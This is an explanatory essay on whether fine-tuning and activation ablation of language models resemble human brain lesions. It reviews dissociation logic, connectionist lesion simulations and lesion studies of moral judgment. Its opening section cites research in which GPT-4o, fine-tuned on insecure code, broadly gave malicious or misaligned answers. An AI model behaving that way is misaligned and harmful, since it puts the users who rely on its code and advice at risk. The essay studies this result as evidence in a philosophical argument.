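# Are fine-tuning and activation ablation valid analogues of human brain lesions?

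## What is being compared, and why does it matter for modularity?

Neuropsychologists study people with local brain damage to learn how the mind is organised. If an injury takes away one ability and leaves another intact, the two abilities probably depend on partly different machinery. Researchers can study large language models, the neural networks that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, by changing them and observing the effects. They can train a finished model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) or switch off chosen components (ablation). Whether either procedure resembles a brain injury matters for an argument about morality that draws on both fields.

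1. Focal damage to the human brain can disturb one aspect of moral judgment and spare others.
2. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples changes its conduct broadly.
3. Therefore human morality has separable parts, and the model's does not.

Both premises have decent support. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They found the patients unusually willing to put the greater total good first in certain dilemmas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected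 questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. They call this spread emergent misalignment.

That leads easily to the idea of a unified moral factor, a single internal variable that governs a model's conduct across moral domains. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, comes close to this idea in its discussion of a "goodness" direction inside the model, but expresses doubt that the direction tracks real goodness or drives the model.

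The conclusion follows from the two premises only if focal brain damage and narrow fine-tuning test the same thing, so that either procedure would reveal separable parts in a system that has them. The argument leaves this third premise unstated. If it is false, a single system could lose one ability and keep the others when someone removes a piece of it, yet change its behavior broadly when someone retrains it. Both of the stated premises would be true of that system, and the argument would show both that it has separable parts and that it lacks them.

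The body is a loose analogy, because parts that cannot evolve independently can still be removed independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports an objection by Woodward and Cowie that evolution cannot change the number of lungs without changing other traits, because the mechanisms that produce two lungs depend on those that produce the body's left-right symmetry. Yet a surgeon can remove one lung and leave both kidneys in place, and the evolutionary constraint does not imply that lungs and kidneys are one organ.

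The hidden premise might still hold for brains and language models, but it needs a defence that depends on what each procedure physically does and what "separable" means.

### Lesions and dissociations

A lesion is damage that destroys or disconnects tissue in part of the brain. Strokes cause many lesions, and surgeons make some on purpose, for instance to relieve tremor. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) describes how early research relied on single patients. An iron rod destroyed part of Phineas Gage's prefrontal cortex, and his case helped researchers link that region to social inhibition. The case of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., helped them link memory to the hippocampi, a pair of structures deep in the brain.

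Lesions have an advantage over brain scans, which can show that a region is active during a task but not that it is needed. If damage to a region impairs the task, the damage is enough to cause the impairment, though other causes may exist. For example, Joutsa and colleagues note that lesions outside the hippocampus can also produce amnesia.

A dissociation occurs when an intervention impairs one task and spares another. Thomas, Purser and colleagues explain in *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?* that some researchers use the word more loosely, for any lesion that impairs one task more than the other. In a double dissociation, one intervention impairs task A and spares task B, and another does the reverse.

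The textbook example comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In 1861 Paul Broca traced a patient's loss of speech to the left frontal lobe, and about a decade later Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe. People with Broca's aphasia have great trouble producing speech but, in the classical description, understand it fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly. This second pattern matters because Broca's patients alone could be explained by speaking being harder than understanding, so that almost any damage would impair it first. Wernicke's patients make that explanation much less plausible.

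Many neuropsychologists treat a double dissociation as evidence that the mind is modular. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, point out that this link is disputed and that there are several accounts of modularity. What a lesion could show depends on which account is used.

### Three senses of modularity

Jerry Fodor gave the strictest account of modularity in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine features of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic pattern of breakdown, and counted a system as modular if it has most of them to a fair degree. The most important feature is encapsulation. An encapsulated system cannot use information from elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Visual illusions are the usual example. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines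 make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them.

Fodor thought that perception and language have modules of this kind but that belief formation and practical reasoning do not, since almost anything a person knows may bear on what to believe. Moral judgment seems to belong in the second group, because whether it was wrong to push someone can depend on what the pusher knew, intended or had promised. So a selective moral deficit in a patient would not show that people have a Fodorian module for morality, and a language model that lacked one would not differ from people in that respect. If the disputed argument is about encapsulation, it fails whether or not fine-tuning resembles a lesion.

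A looser account requires only functional specialisation. In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) base their concept of a module on this idea instead of Fodor's criteria. For them, a module is a part that does a particular job, though it may use outside information and need not be in one place. Many lesion researchers have used a similar concept. According to *From Action to Cognition*, lesion studies have contributed mainly by identifying functional components of the mind, and some of them paid little attention to the exact location of the damage.

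However, specialised parts do not guarantee clean dissociations. If one part prepares the input for several others, damage to it will impair those parts too. A region can also serve more than one purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to faces but which also responds to cars and birds.

Separate modifiability is the account closest to the disputed argument. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change without the other changing. To show this, an experimenter looks for two manipulations, one that influences only the first part and one that influences only the second. For example, when a person listens for a faint tone, making the tone louder should affect how well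 they hear it, while paying them more for correct detections should affect how readily they say "yes". If each manipulation changes only its own measure, hearing and deciding are separately modifiable. A double dissociation has the same structure, with lesions as the manipulations.

Sternberg's definition does not restrict the kind of manipulation, so lesions and fine-tuning could both qualify. Two manipulations that each change a different part, leaving the other unchanged, are enough to show that the parts can change separately. A single manipulation that changes both is much weaker evidence that they are inseparable, because a different manipulation might have changed only one. The broad effects reported in Premise 2 are therefore not nearly enough to show that the model's morality has no separable parts.

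The conclusion about humans is also less settled than it sounds. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute in moral psychology. According to the theory of dyadic morality, diverse moral judgments are largely based on perceived harm to a person. According to moral foundations theory, they involve several dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Empirical studies often find more than one dimension, but the dimensions correlate, and brain imaging shows overlapping activity in which the separate concerns are still distinguishable. People's moral capacities may therefore be only partly separable. The same could be true of models, and a yes-or-no contrast between people and models would miss this.

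### What fine-tuning and ablation act on

A language model consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. They stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and each input. A model that processes a recipe and then a contract uses the same weights for both but produces different activations.

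Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running record for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Some of the components that do this, called attention heads, carry information from one token to another, for example from the subject of a sentence to its verb. Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the stream to an addressable memory in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

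As Millière and Buckner describe, a network usually represents a concept by a pattern of activity across many units, and a single unit takes part in the patterns for several concepts. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, which is a pattern across the whole set of activations that may carry one piece of information, such as whether a text is in French. A direction does not have a location in the way a patch of cortex does.

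Fine-tuning shows a model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Developers often use a form that needs less computation, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small change that is added to them. Neither form removes a component from the network, and the network may well acquire an ability or a habit. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it, it did so more than 80% of the time on coding tasks like those in the fine-tuning data.

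Ablation needs no new training. The researcher removes or replaces the contribution of chosen units, attention heads, directions or weights, runs the model, and compares its behaviour with that of the intact network. Millière and Buckner liken targeted ablation to the study of brain lesions. They also warn that where many units jointly represent many concepts, disabling a few disturbs more than one function and makes the result hard to interpret. Self-repair is a further complication, because the rest of the network compensates for the missing part within the same run.

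Removing a direction avoids some of this trouble but looks less like a lesion. Soligo (2025) describes it as projecting the direction out of the residual stream, which removes one pattern from the model's running activations but leaves the units that carried it working. No stroke removes a single pattern while sparing the cells that carry it.

### Removal and learning

The procedures differ in whether they remove or teach something, and in whether the subject is a person or a model.

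| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | Brain lesion | Ablation |
| **Learning** | Teaching, practice, experience | Fine-tuning |

The disputed argument takes its human evidence from the top left and its model evidence from the bottom right, so it compares people with models and removal with learning at the same time. If the results differ, either difference may be the cause, and we cannot tell which from these two findings alone.

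Comparisons along a row or down a column do not have this defect. Researchers have long studied removal in artificial networks, the top right corner, using networks much simpler than language models. Thomas and colleagues describe a small network that learned to form English past tenses by two routes. Damage to one route did more harm to regular verbs such as "walk", and damage to the other did more harm to irregular verbs such as "go". This result can be compared with removal results in patients without changing the type of intervention.

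Lesions and fine-tuning both change a system lastingly, and researchers can test the changed system on many tasks, which gives the hidden premise some support. But a focal lesion is limited in space, while narrow fine-tuning is limited in its training examples. In a lesion, the blocked artery or the surgeon's instrument determines which tissue dies, regardless of what that tissue did. Fine-tuning can change any weights that help produce the desired answers, including weights that other behaviours also depend on. The closest human counterpart to premise 2 would be to measure how someone with an intact brain behaves in the rest of life after practising a single kind of wrongdoing for months.

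## When does a brain lesion show that two functions are separate?

After an operation that removed parts of both temporal lobes, Henry Molaison could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Most memory researchers of the 1960s believed that information reached long-term memory by way of short-term memory. His case fitted their view, because he might have lost only the later stage. The case of another patient, K.F., contradicted it. After a severe head injury, K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material at a normal level. The finding shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without first passing through short-term memory.

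In *Double Dissociation*, Davies uses the two patients to illustrate how brain damage can inform a theory of the healthy mind. Inferring such a theory from their deficits depends on several assumptions about damage and people.

### What the inference assumes

One of these assumptions is that brain damage can impair or delete components of the mind and the connections between them, but cannot add new ones. The psychologist Max Coltheart calls this subtractivity, and Alfonso Caramazza calls it transparency. If it were false, K.F.'s normal long-term memory might depend on a system that formed after his injury and that healthy people lack. Davies notes that a patient can work around a deficit without violating the assumption, as long as the workaround makes new use of existing components. Fine-tuning violates the assumption because training can give a model a behavior it never had.

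A closely related assumption is that undamaged components go on working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably not correct in general. She proposes instead that processing is graded, distributed and interactive, so damage in one place alters what happens elsewhere. She reinterprets three dissociations this way, including the selective loss of knowledge about living things, and finds the resulting theories more plausible. Whether the assumption holds depends largely on what "as before" means, because an undamaged unit in a network may still respond to its inputs by the same rule even though the inputs have changed.

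Caramazza's assumption of universality is that all healthy people share one functional architecture, though some may run parts of it more efficiently than others. Without this assumption, nobody could combine Molaison's case with K.F.'s, because the two men might have had differently organised memories.

What lesions can reveal also depends on anatomy. Coltheart points out that a mind could have separate functional modules whose tissue is so thoroughly mixed that almost any injury would affect many of them, and patients would never reveal the modules. Even two modules with their own tissue may be so close together that one injury usually destroys both. Neuropsychologists therefore treat the joint loss of two abilities as weak evidence that they depend on a single system. Broad effects from narrow fine-tuning are likewise weak evidence that the affected behaviors depend on a single system.

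### Resource artefacts

Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same resource, and A needs 80% of it while B needs 40%. A lesion that leaves 60% will impair A and spare B, although one system performs both. Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact. His example is a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern does not show that they depend on a separate reading system.

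A patient who is impaired on task A but not task B may have lost part of a single resource that both tasks use, if A needs 80% of it and B needs only 40%. Damage to this resource could not impair B and spare A, because a lesion that leaves less than 40% also leaves less than 80%. A second patient who is impaired on B but not A therefore rules out this explanation.

The argument is weaker when performance declines gradually. Performance on task A might hold up under modest damage and then drop sharply, while performance on task B falls steadily as damage increases. The following figures are invented, but they have the same pattern as a case Shallice described.

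| | Resource left | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient 1** | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| **Patient 2** | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Two patients can show opposite patterns across tasks A and B even if both tasks depend on a single resource. Patient 1 may do better on A than on B, and patient 2 better on B than on A, while patient 1 outscores patient 2 on both tasks because patient 1 has more of the resource left. Shallice therefore recommends comparing the patients with each other on each task. For a double dissociation, one should be better at A and the other at B. A single resource cannot produce that result unless having more of it sometimes makes performance worse.

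Some real patients meet this criterion. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* cites two people with acquired reading disorders. C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. C.A.V. did better than P.W. on abstract words but worse on concrete ones, so differing amounts of a single resource cannot explain both patients' scores.

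A double dissociation between abstract and concrete words does not show that the brain has a separate module for each. Davies describes a system with two parts that both contribute to both tasks. If task A relies more on one part and task B on the other, partial damage to each part, in different patients, can produce a double dissociation. Sometimes there may be no distinct parts. Two people with blind spots at different places in the visual field form a double dissociation, since each can see where the other cannot, yet the cells that handle those two places belong to one continuous map.

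### Opposite deficits from a single network

Psychologists have built such systems in the form of connectionist models, which are small artificial networks that learn a task like reading. Researchers can damage these networks and compare their errors with those of patients.

An early target was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and it was unclear why the two kinds of error occur together. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes a model that Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice published in 1991. The model linked the spelling of 40 short words to 68 features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of metal". A layer of intermediate units turned the letters into a rough first version of the meaning. A loop through 60 "clean-up"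 units then pulled this version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned, a stable end point called an attractor.

Hinton and Shallice damaged the trained network at many sites. Damage at almost every site produced visual errors ("cat" becoming "cot"), semantic errors ("cat" becoming "dog") and errors that were both ("cat" becoming "rat"), all more often than expected by chance. Visual errors were more common after damage near the units representing letters, and semantic errors after damage near the units representing meanings. A single lesion could therefore explain a combination of symptoms that might otherwise seem to require several lesions.

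After ablation of connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% in any other category. The network had no separate store for food words, though a neuropsychologist who saw this profile in a patient might well conclude that the brain has one. The effect did not appear after other ablations, or after the same ablation in a second copy of the network trained from different random starting weights. Two systems with the same architecture and training set can therefore break down differently, which should worry anyone who relies on universality to combine single cases.

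The next model, by Plaut and Shallice, bears most directly on C.A.V. and P.W. They trained a similar network on concrete and abstract words and gave the concrete words more features of meaning. As Davies reports, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units severely impaired abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words depended more on the clean-up loop because their richer meanings had formed stronger attractors during training. Abstract words had less support from the loop and depended more on the direct pathway.

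Plaut (1995) used this result in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* to argue against the view that the mind consists of encapsulated modules, each dedicated to one function. Both pathways in his network processed every word. The network's real division was between making a first approximation and refining it, but someone who knew only the reading scores would have mistaken it for a division between abstract and concrete words.

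Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over whether this is a double dissociation without modules is mostly about the word "module", since the two pathways are different parts and a researcher can damage either one alone. The pathways would probably count as modules on Sternberg's definition, but they are not modules for the two tasks that dissociate.

Bullinaria also warns that results from very small networks can be misleading. When a network has few units, a single unit may act as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in almost any direction. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he found that these double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, which spread their processing more widely. Only single dissociations remained: regular items, those that follow a rule, survived more damage than exceptions. However, frequent practice also protects an item, so damage spread across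 a whole network can still produce a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items.

Results in *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) suggest that a local ablation has a selective effect only if the parts of a network have specialised to some degree. Medler and colleagues trained networks on logic problems and removed one unit at a time. In one network, removing a particular unit caused errors only on "if... then" problems, and removing another caused errors only on "not both... and" problems. In the intact network, however, the first unit responded to both kinds of problem. The errors showed that the units were specialised but were misleading about what the first unit did.

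### Different kinds of simulated damage

Researchers can damage a network by cutting connections, removing units, adding random noise to the weights or to the units' activity, or shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Early studies suggested that the choice of method made little difference. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) tested this on two existing models.

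One was a model of general knowledge that linked the names of objects to what they look like and what people say about them. Its developers had used it to explain a difference between two groups of patients. People who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often have more trouble with living things than with artefacts, while people with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of both about equally. In the original simulations, adding noise to the weights reproduced the first pattern and cutting connections reproduced the second. The developers concluded that the two diseases might damage the same system in different ways.

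Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of 48 items. With one set, they reproduced the original results. With the other, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts slightly but consistently more than the naming of animals, the opposite of the deficit usually seen after encephalitis. Shrinking the weights impaired performance on animals more after training on one set and performance on artefacts more after training on the other. The two sets looked much alike but differed in statistical details, such as how closely the animals resembled one another.

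The second model performed routine sequences of actions, and every type of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects on it. Guest and colleagues conclude that the type of damage matters when the behaviour depends on statistical regularities in what the network learned. A selective deficit may then reflect those regularities more than any division in the system. If the type of damage can reverse a dissociation within one small network, we should be wary of comparing a lesion in one system with retraining in another.

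### Evidence that falls short of proof

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that two functions have separate modules, but he argues that neuropsychologists never needed proof. Like other scientists, they infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation can make one theory more probable than another.

He puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let T1 be the theory that one route performs both tasks, T2 the theory that each task has its own route, and DD the observed double dissociation. Then

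P(T2 | DD) / P(T1 | DD) = [P(DD | T2) / P(DD | T1)] × [P(T2) / P(T1)].

The last ratio is how much more probable T2 was than T1 beforehand. The middle ratio is how much more probable the double dissociation is if T2 is true than if T1 is true. When the middle ratio is greater than one, the evidence favours T2, although T1 may still be more probable overall if it was much more probable to begin with.

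Davies uses a simulation by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow to estimate how likely a double dissociation is if there is only one route. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. On their strictest criterion, 126 copies had lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy had lost regular verbs and kept irregular ones. The chance that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore about 1.3 in a million.

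Davies then uses invented numbers to show how the location of the lesions could strengthen the evidence for two routes. He imagines a brain with only two locations and assumes that a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 if there is a single route. He assumes that two routes are equally likely to be mixed throughout the brain or to have separate locations. If the routes are in separate places and the two patients' lesions are too, he sets the probability of a double dissociation at 0.1. Averaging over all the possibilities makes a double dissociation 25.5 times as likely with two routes as with one. If scans show that the patients' lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. This increase depends on the routes probably being in the same places in both patients, which is a version of universality.

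The reasoning is sound, but published cases may not justify such large ratios, because neuropsychologists see many patients and write about the most striking. Someone who searched through all 13,720 damaged networks would have found a double dissociation produced by a single route. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve. To judge a double dissociation, we need to know how many patients the researchers examined and how often each pattern occurred. Plunkett and Bandelow note that a single-route theory predicts that one pattern will be more common, whereas a modular theory does not. The evidence on reading is very lopsided. By 1993 researchers had described more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, most of whom read concrete words better, but Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient, C.A.V., who read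 abstract words better.

A more basic limitation is that the ratio compares only the theories someone has thought to include. Opposite deficits from lesions in different places are much more likely if there are two dedicated routes than if there is one undivided system. But they are also quite likely in a network like Plaut's, where both tasks use both pathways to different degrees. The deficits may therefore hardly help us choose between dedicated routes and a network like Plaut's, and knowing where the lesions are does not change this. Davies cautions that evidence for a two-route theory over one rival need not favour it over the others. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not generally a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers need to judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

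A well-documented double dissociation is thus good evidence that a system is not uniform and that the two tasks depend on it differently. Showing that each task has its own part requires more evidence, such as what the parts do when they are intact.

### How real lesions differ from clean removal

The simulations at least remove exactly what the researcher chooses. Brain injuries are less selective, including those of the patients on whom Wernicke based his theory of aphasia. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* (Roelofs, 2024) reviews the four patients for whom he had autopsy results. The most famous, Susanne Rother, was a 75-year-old stroke patient who spoke fluently but understood words poorly. She had damage to the upper part of the left temporal lobe, but she also had dementia, and her whole brain had shrunk. Wernicke admitted that his notes on her lacked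 detail. Rosina Peter, who lost her speech but still understood others, had extensive damage under Broca's area to the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions.

Strokes are a particular problem because a blocked artery cuts off blood to the tissue it supplies, so certain neighbouring regions tend to die together in patient after patient. If only one of two such regions matters for speech, patients with damage to the other will usually have speech problems too, and a researcher who tests one region at a time may blame the wrong one. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, cite simulations by Mah and colleagues in which the true answer was known and methods of this kind made substantial errors.

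A region can also seem necessary for a task when it does none of the relevant processing, because damage to it can cause a real deficit indirectly. Thomas and colleagues explain that the lesion may have cut fibres that pass through the region on their way between other regions, or disturbed a distant, intact region that depended on the damaged one for metabolic support. Neurologists call such remote effects diaschisis.

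The Sprague effect, for example, directly contradicts the locality assumption. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain can impair vision, and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus on the other side, can partly restore it. If the first lesion had removed one part and left the others working as before, the second should not have helped.

The brain also reorganises after an injury. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, describes how people can keep or regain a function when the remaining regions cooperate in new ways. A patient who passes a test years after a stroke may therefore be doing it differently from a healthy person. Testing soon after the injury reduces this problem, but remote effects may still be present then.

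Even without reorganisation, a spared ability does not show that the damaged region played no part in it. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Someone who loses the use of one hand can still lift the cup with the other. When two brain structures can each support the same ability, damage to both can do more harm than the two separate injuries added together. Every dissociation includes a claim that some task was spared, so hidden backups can make two functions look more separate than they are.

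One remedy is to analyse combinations of damaged regions instead of one region at a time. Zavaglia and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's success among its members. A region's Shapley value is how much performance improves when the region is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added to an empty brain. If either of two regions is enough for a task, single lesions will make both look irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, because each is added before the other in half the orders and produces the whole improvement in those orders.

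Zavaglia and colleagues applied the method to 148 people with acute strokes, dividing each side of the brain into eight regions. Eight regions can be intact or damaged in 256 combinations, but they had fewer than 80 patients for each side, so a statistical model had to predict the missing scores. The version they recommend uses a linear predictor, which may miss some of the interactions that make the method attractive. They also measured only the overall severity of each stroke, adding up scores for abilities as different as speech and leg movement. To find out whether two functions are separate, researchers would have to score each function separately and compare how much each region contributes to the two.

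## What have brain lesions shown about moral judgment?

Most of the evidence that a focal lesion can disturb one aspect of moral judgment and spare others comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A burst aneurysm or the removal of a tumour can destroy this region on both sides of the brain. These patients usually keep their intelligence and can still state ordinary moral rules, but they lose much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Researchers have therefore studied them to test whether emotion helps to produce moral judgments or only follows from them.

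### Sacrificial dilemmas after prefrontal damage

Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to their six patients, to 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and to 12 healthy people. Each ended with a question about whether the reader would do a certain thing to gain some benefit. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were personal moral dilemmas, in which the proposed action was more upsetting, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

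On the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, the patients' answers did not differ significantly from the comparison groups'. The patients said "yes" more often to the personal dilemmas, and the difference came from 13 "high-conflict" cases on which the comparison groups were divided, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. The odds that a patient would say "yes" to such a case were 4.7 times those for a healthy person and 5.4 times those for a person with brain damage elsewhere. Every patient said "no" to all eight of the remaining personal dilemmas, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

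Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fall back on two explicit rules, one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. Abandoning the baby breaks the first rule and saves no one, so the patients refuse like everyone else. Smothering the baby breaks the first rule but satisfies the second. In such a case, most people's judgment is strongly influenced by their horror at the act, which the patients barely feel.

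A second research group found much the same pattern. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept personal violations and did so faster, but their answers to impersonal and non-moral dilemmas were normal.

Two findings count against the objection that the damage simply affected the hardest questions, which would make the result a resource artefact of the kind Shallice described. Healthy people did take longer over the high-conflict dilemmas, and they almost unanimously rejected the low-conflict ones, where a moderate impairment might therefore not show. But a general loss of ability does not explain why the patients said "yes" more often on every one of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, and a later experiment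 found a selective deficit on questions that were no harder than the rest.

### Judging what someone intended

*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) used more ordinary events instead of dilemmas. For example, someone puts a white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison, and the belief is either true or false. This gives four cases: a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt to harm and a successful one. Nine patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, seven people with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people rated such acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

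The patients differed from the other groups only on failed attempts, which they rated as more permissible than the other groups did. All nine rated failed attempts, such as trying and failing to poison a friend, as more permissible than accidents, such as poisoning a friend by mistake. But they could still grasp intentions. They rated a failed attempt as worse than an innocent act with the same harmless result, and they judged accidents normally, which also requires considering what the person believed. No group took longer to judge failed attempts than to judge the other cases.

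Young and colleagues think the patients understand a harmful intention but do not react to it emotionally, so they judge mainly by the outcome. The study did not measure emotion during the task. Five of the nine patients had also taken part in the earlier dilemma study, so the two results are not fully independent.

A simple lack of emotion cannot be the whole explanation, because patients with the same damage can also overreact. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people, although refusing costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involves real gains and losses, whereas nobody acts on an answer to a dilemma.

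The region's exact contribution is therefore uncertain. One theory, based on brain scans, is that the region combines emotional and other signals into an overall verdict. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, object that damage should then leave patients' answers driven by raw aversion, making them less utilitarian. They propose that the region both gives an act its emotional meaning and revises that meaning in light of the person's goals. Losing the first function would explain the answers to dilemmas, and losing the second would explain the refusals in the game. This fits the results, but a theory with both functions could explain a shift in either direction, so it needs independent evidence about which function each task depends on.

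### Damage that makes people less utilitarian

Damage to the hippocampus appears to have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios, with minor changes for British readers, to five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after brain inflammation. The patients said "yes" to 34% of the high-conflict dilemmas, compared with 65% for 11 healthy men. The patients' answers to the other three kinds of scenario were normal.

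The patients' skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, was higher than the healthy men's for every kind of scenario. When McCormick and colleagues asked the patients how they had decided, they mostly described a gut feeling against harming anyone. The healthy men reported a similar first reaction, but said they then pictured the scene and thought about the lives they could save. The patients rarely pictured the high-conflict scenes, as expected, because hippocampal damage impairs the ability to imagine a scene. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not overcome their first reaction without picturing the scene.

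However, Craver and colleagues found no shift away from utilitarian judgments in amnesic patients whose damage included the hippocampus but extended beyond it. McCormick and colleagues thought the wording might be responsible, because Craver's group had asked what was morally acceptable, while their own study had asked participants what they would do. *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane, 2021) tested both personal and abstract wordings and found that the wording didn't affect the judgments of patients or controls. The amnesic patients were less utilitarian than the controls, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. The study therefore supports the shift, but not the idea that wording explains why Craver's group didn't find it.

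The most dramatic change comes from damage to the basolateral amygdala, one part of the amygdala. *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) studied five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that had left calcium deposits in that part and spared the rest. The patients and 11 healthy controls responded to the same scenarios, translated into Afrikaans. When the choice was whether to sacrifice someone to save others, the patients answered "yes" less often than the controls, by 61 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly on non-moral scenarios or on moral ones without a sacrifice. All 11 controls would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and none of the patients would.

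Van Honk and colleagues infer that the patients can no longer choose on the basis of outcomes, an ability that depends on the same region in rodents. But the patients' aversion to killing may instead have become too strong for any benefit to outweigh. They understood how many people would die, and four of the five said that sacrificing someone was too distressing or painful. More than half of them also approved of encouraging a vaccine that would protect many people but make a few ill, about the same proportion as among the controls. That policy has no identifiable victim, and the patients would be unlikely to approve of it if they ignored benefits to others. The vaccine result comes from a single scenario, however, so it is weak evidence.

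### Two functions or two directions?

These results may look like a double dissociation, but the pattern across the scenarios is different.

| Damage | Non-moral | Impersonal moral | Personal moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ventromedial prefrontal cortex** | Normal | Normal | More "yes" (high-conflict only) |
| **Hippocampus** | Normal | Normal | Fewer "yes" (high-conflict only) |
| **Basolateral amygdala** | Normal | Fewer "yes" | Fewer "yes" |

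Prefrontal and hippocampal damage both change answers to personal dilemmas and leave answers to the same other scenarios unchanged. Amygdala damage also affects impersonal dilemmas, but no group was abnormal on those and normal on the personal ones. The groups' answers shift in opposite directions on one scale, from refusing every sacrifice to accepting every sacrifice.

The opposite shifts still rule out the idea that brain damage of any kind makes people more utilitarian, and they suggest that at least two influences affect the answer. The natural candidates are aversion to the act and concern for the lives at stake. But a "yes" or "no" shows only which influence was stronger. A patient who refuses every sacrifice may feel more aversion than other people or give less weight to the lives saved.

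To separate the two influences, researchers would have to measure each on its own. They could vary the number of lives saved while keeping the act the same, then vary how upsetting the act is while keeping the number the same. If one lesion made people indifferent to the numbers but not to the act, and another did the reverse, that would be a double dissociation. McCormick and colleagues' explanation does not predict one. They suggest that prefrontal patients lose both the mental picture and the aversion, since prefrontal damage also impairs the ability to imagine scenes, and that hippocampal patients lose only the picture. No patient in these studies clearly lost the aversion but kept the picture.

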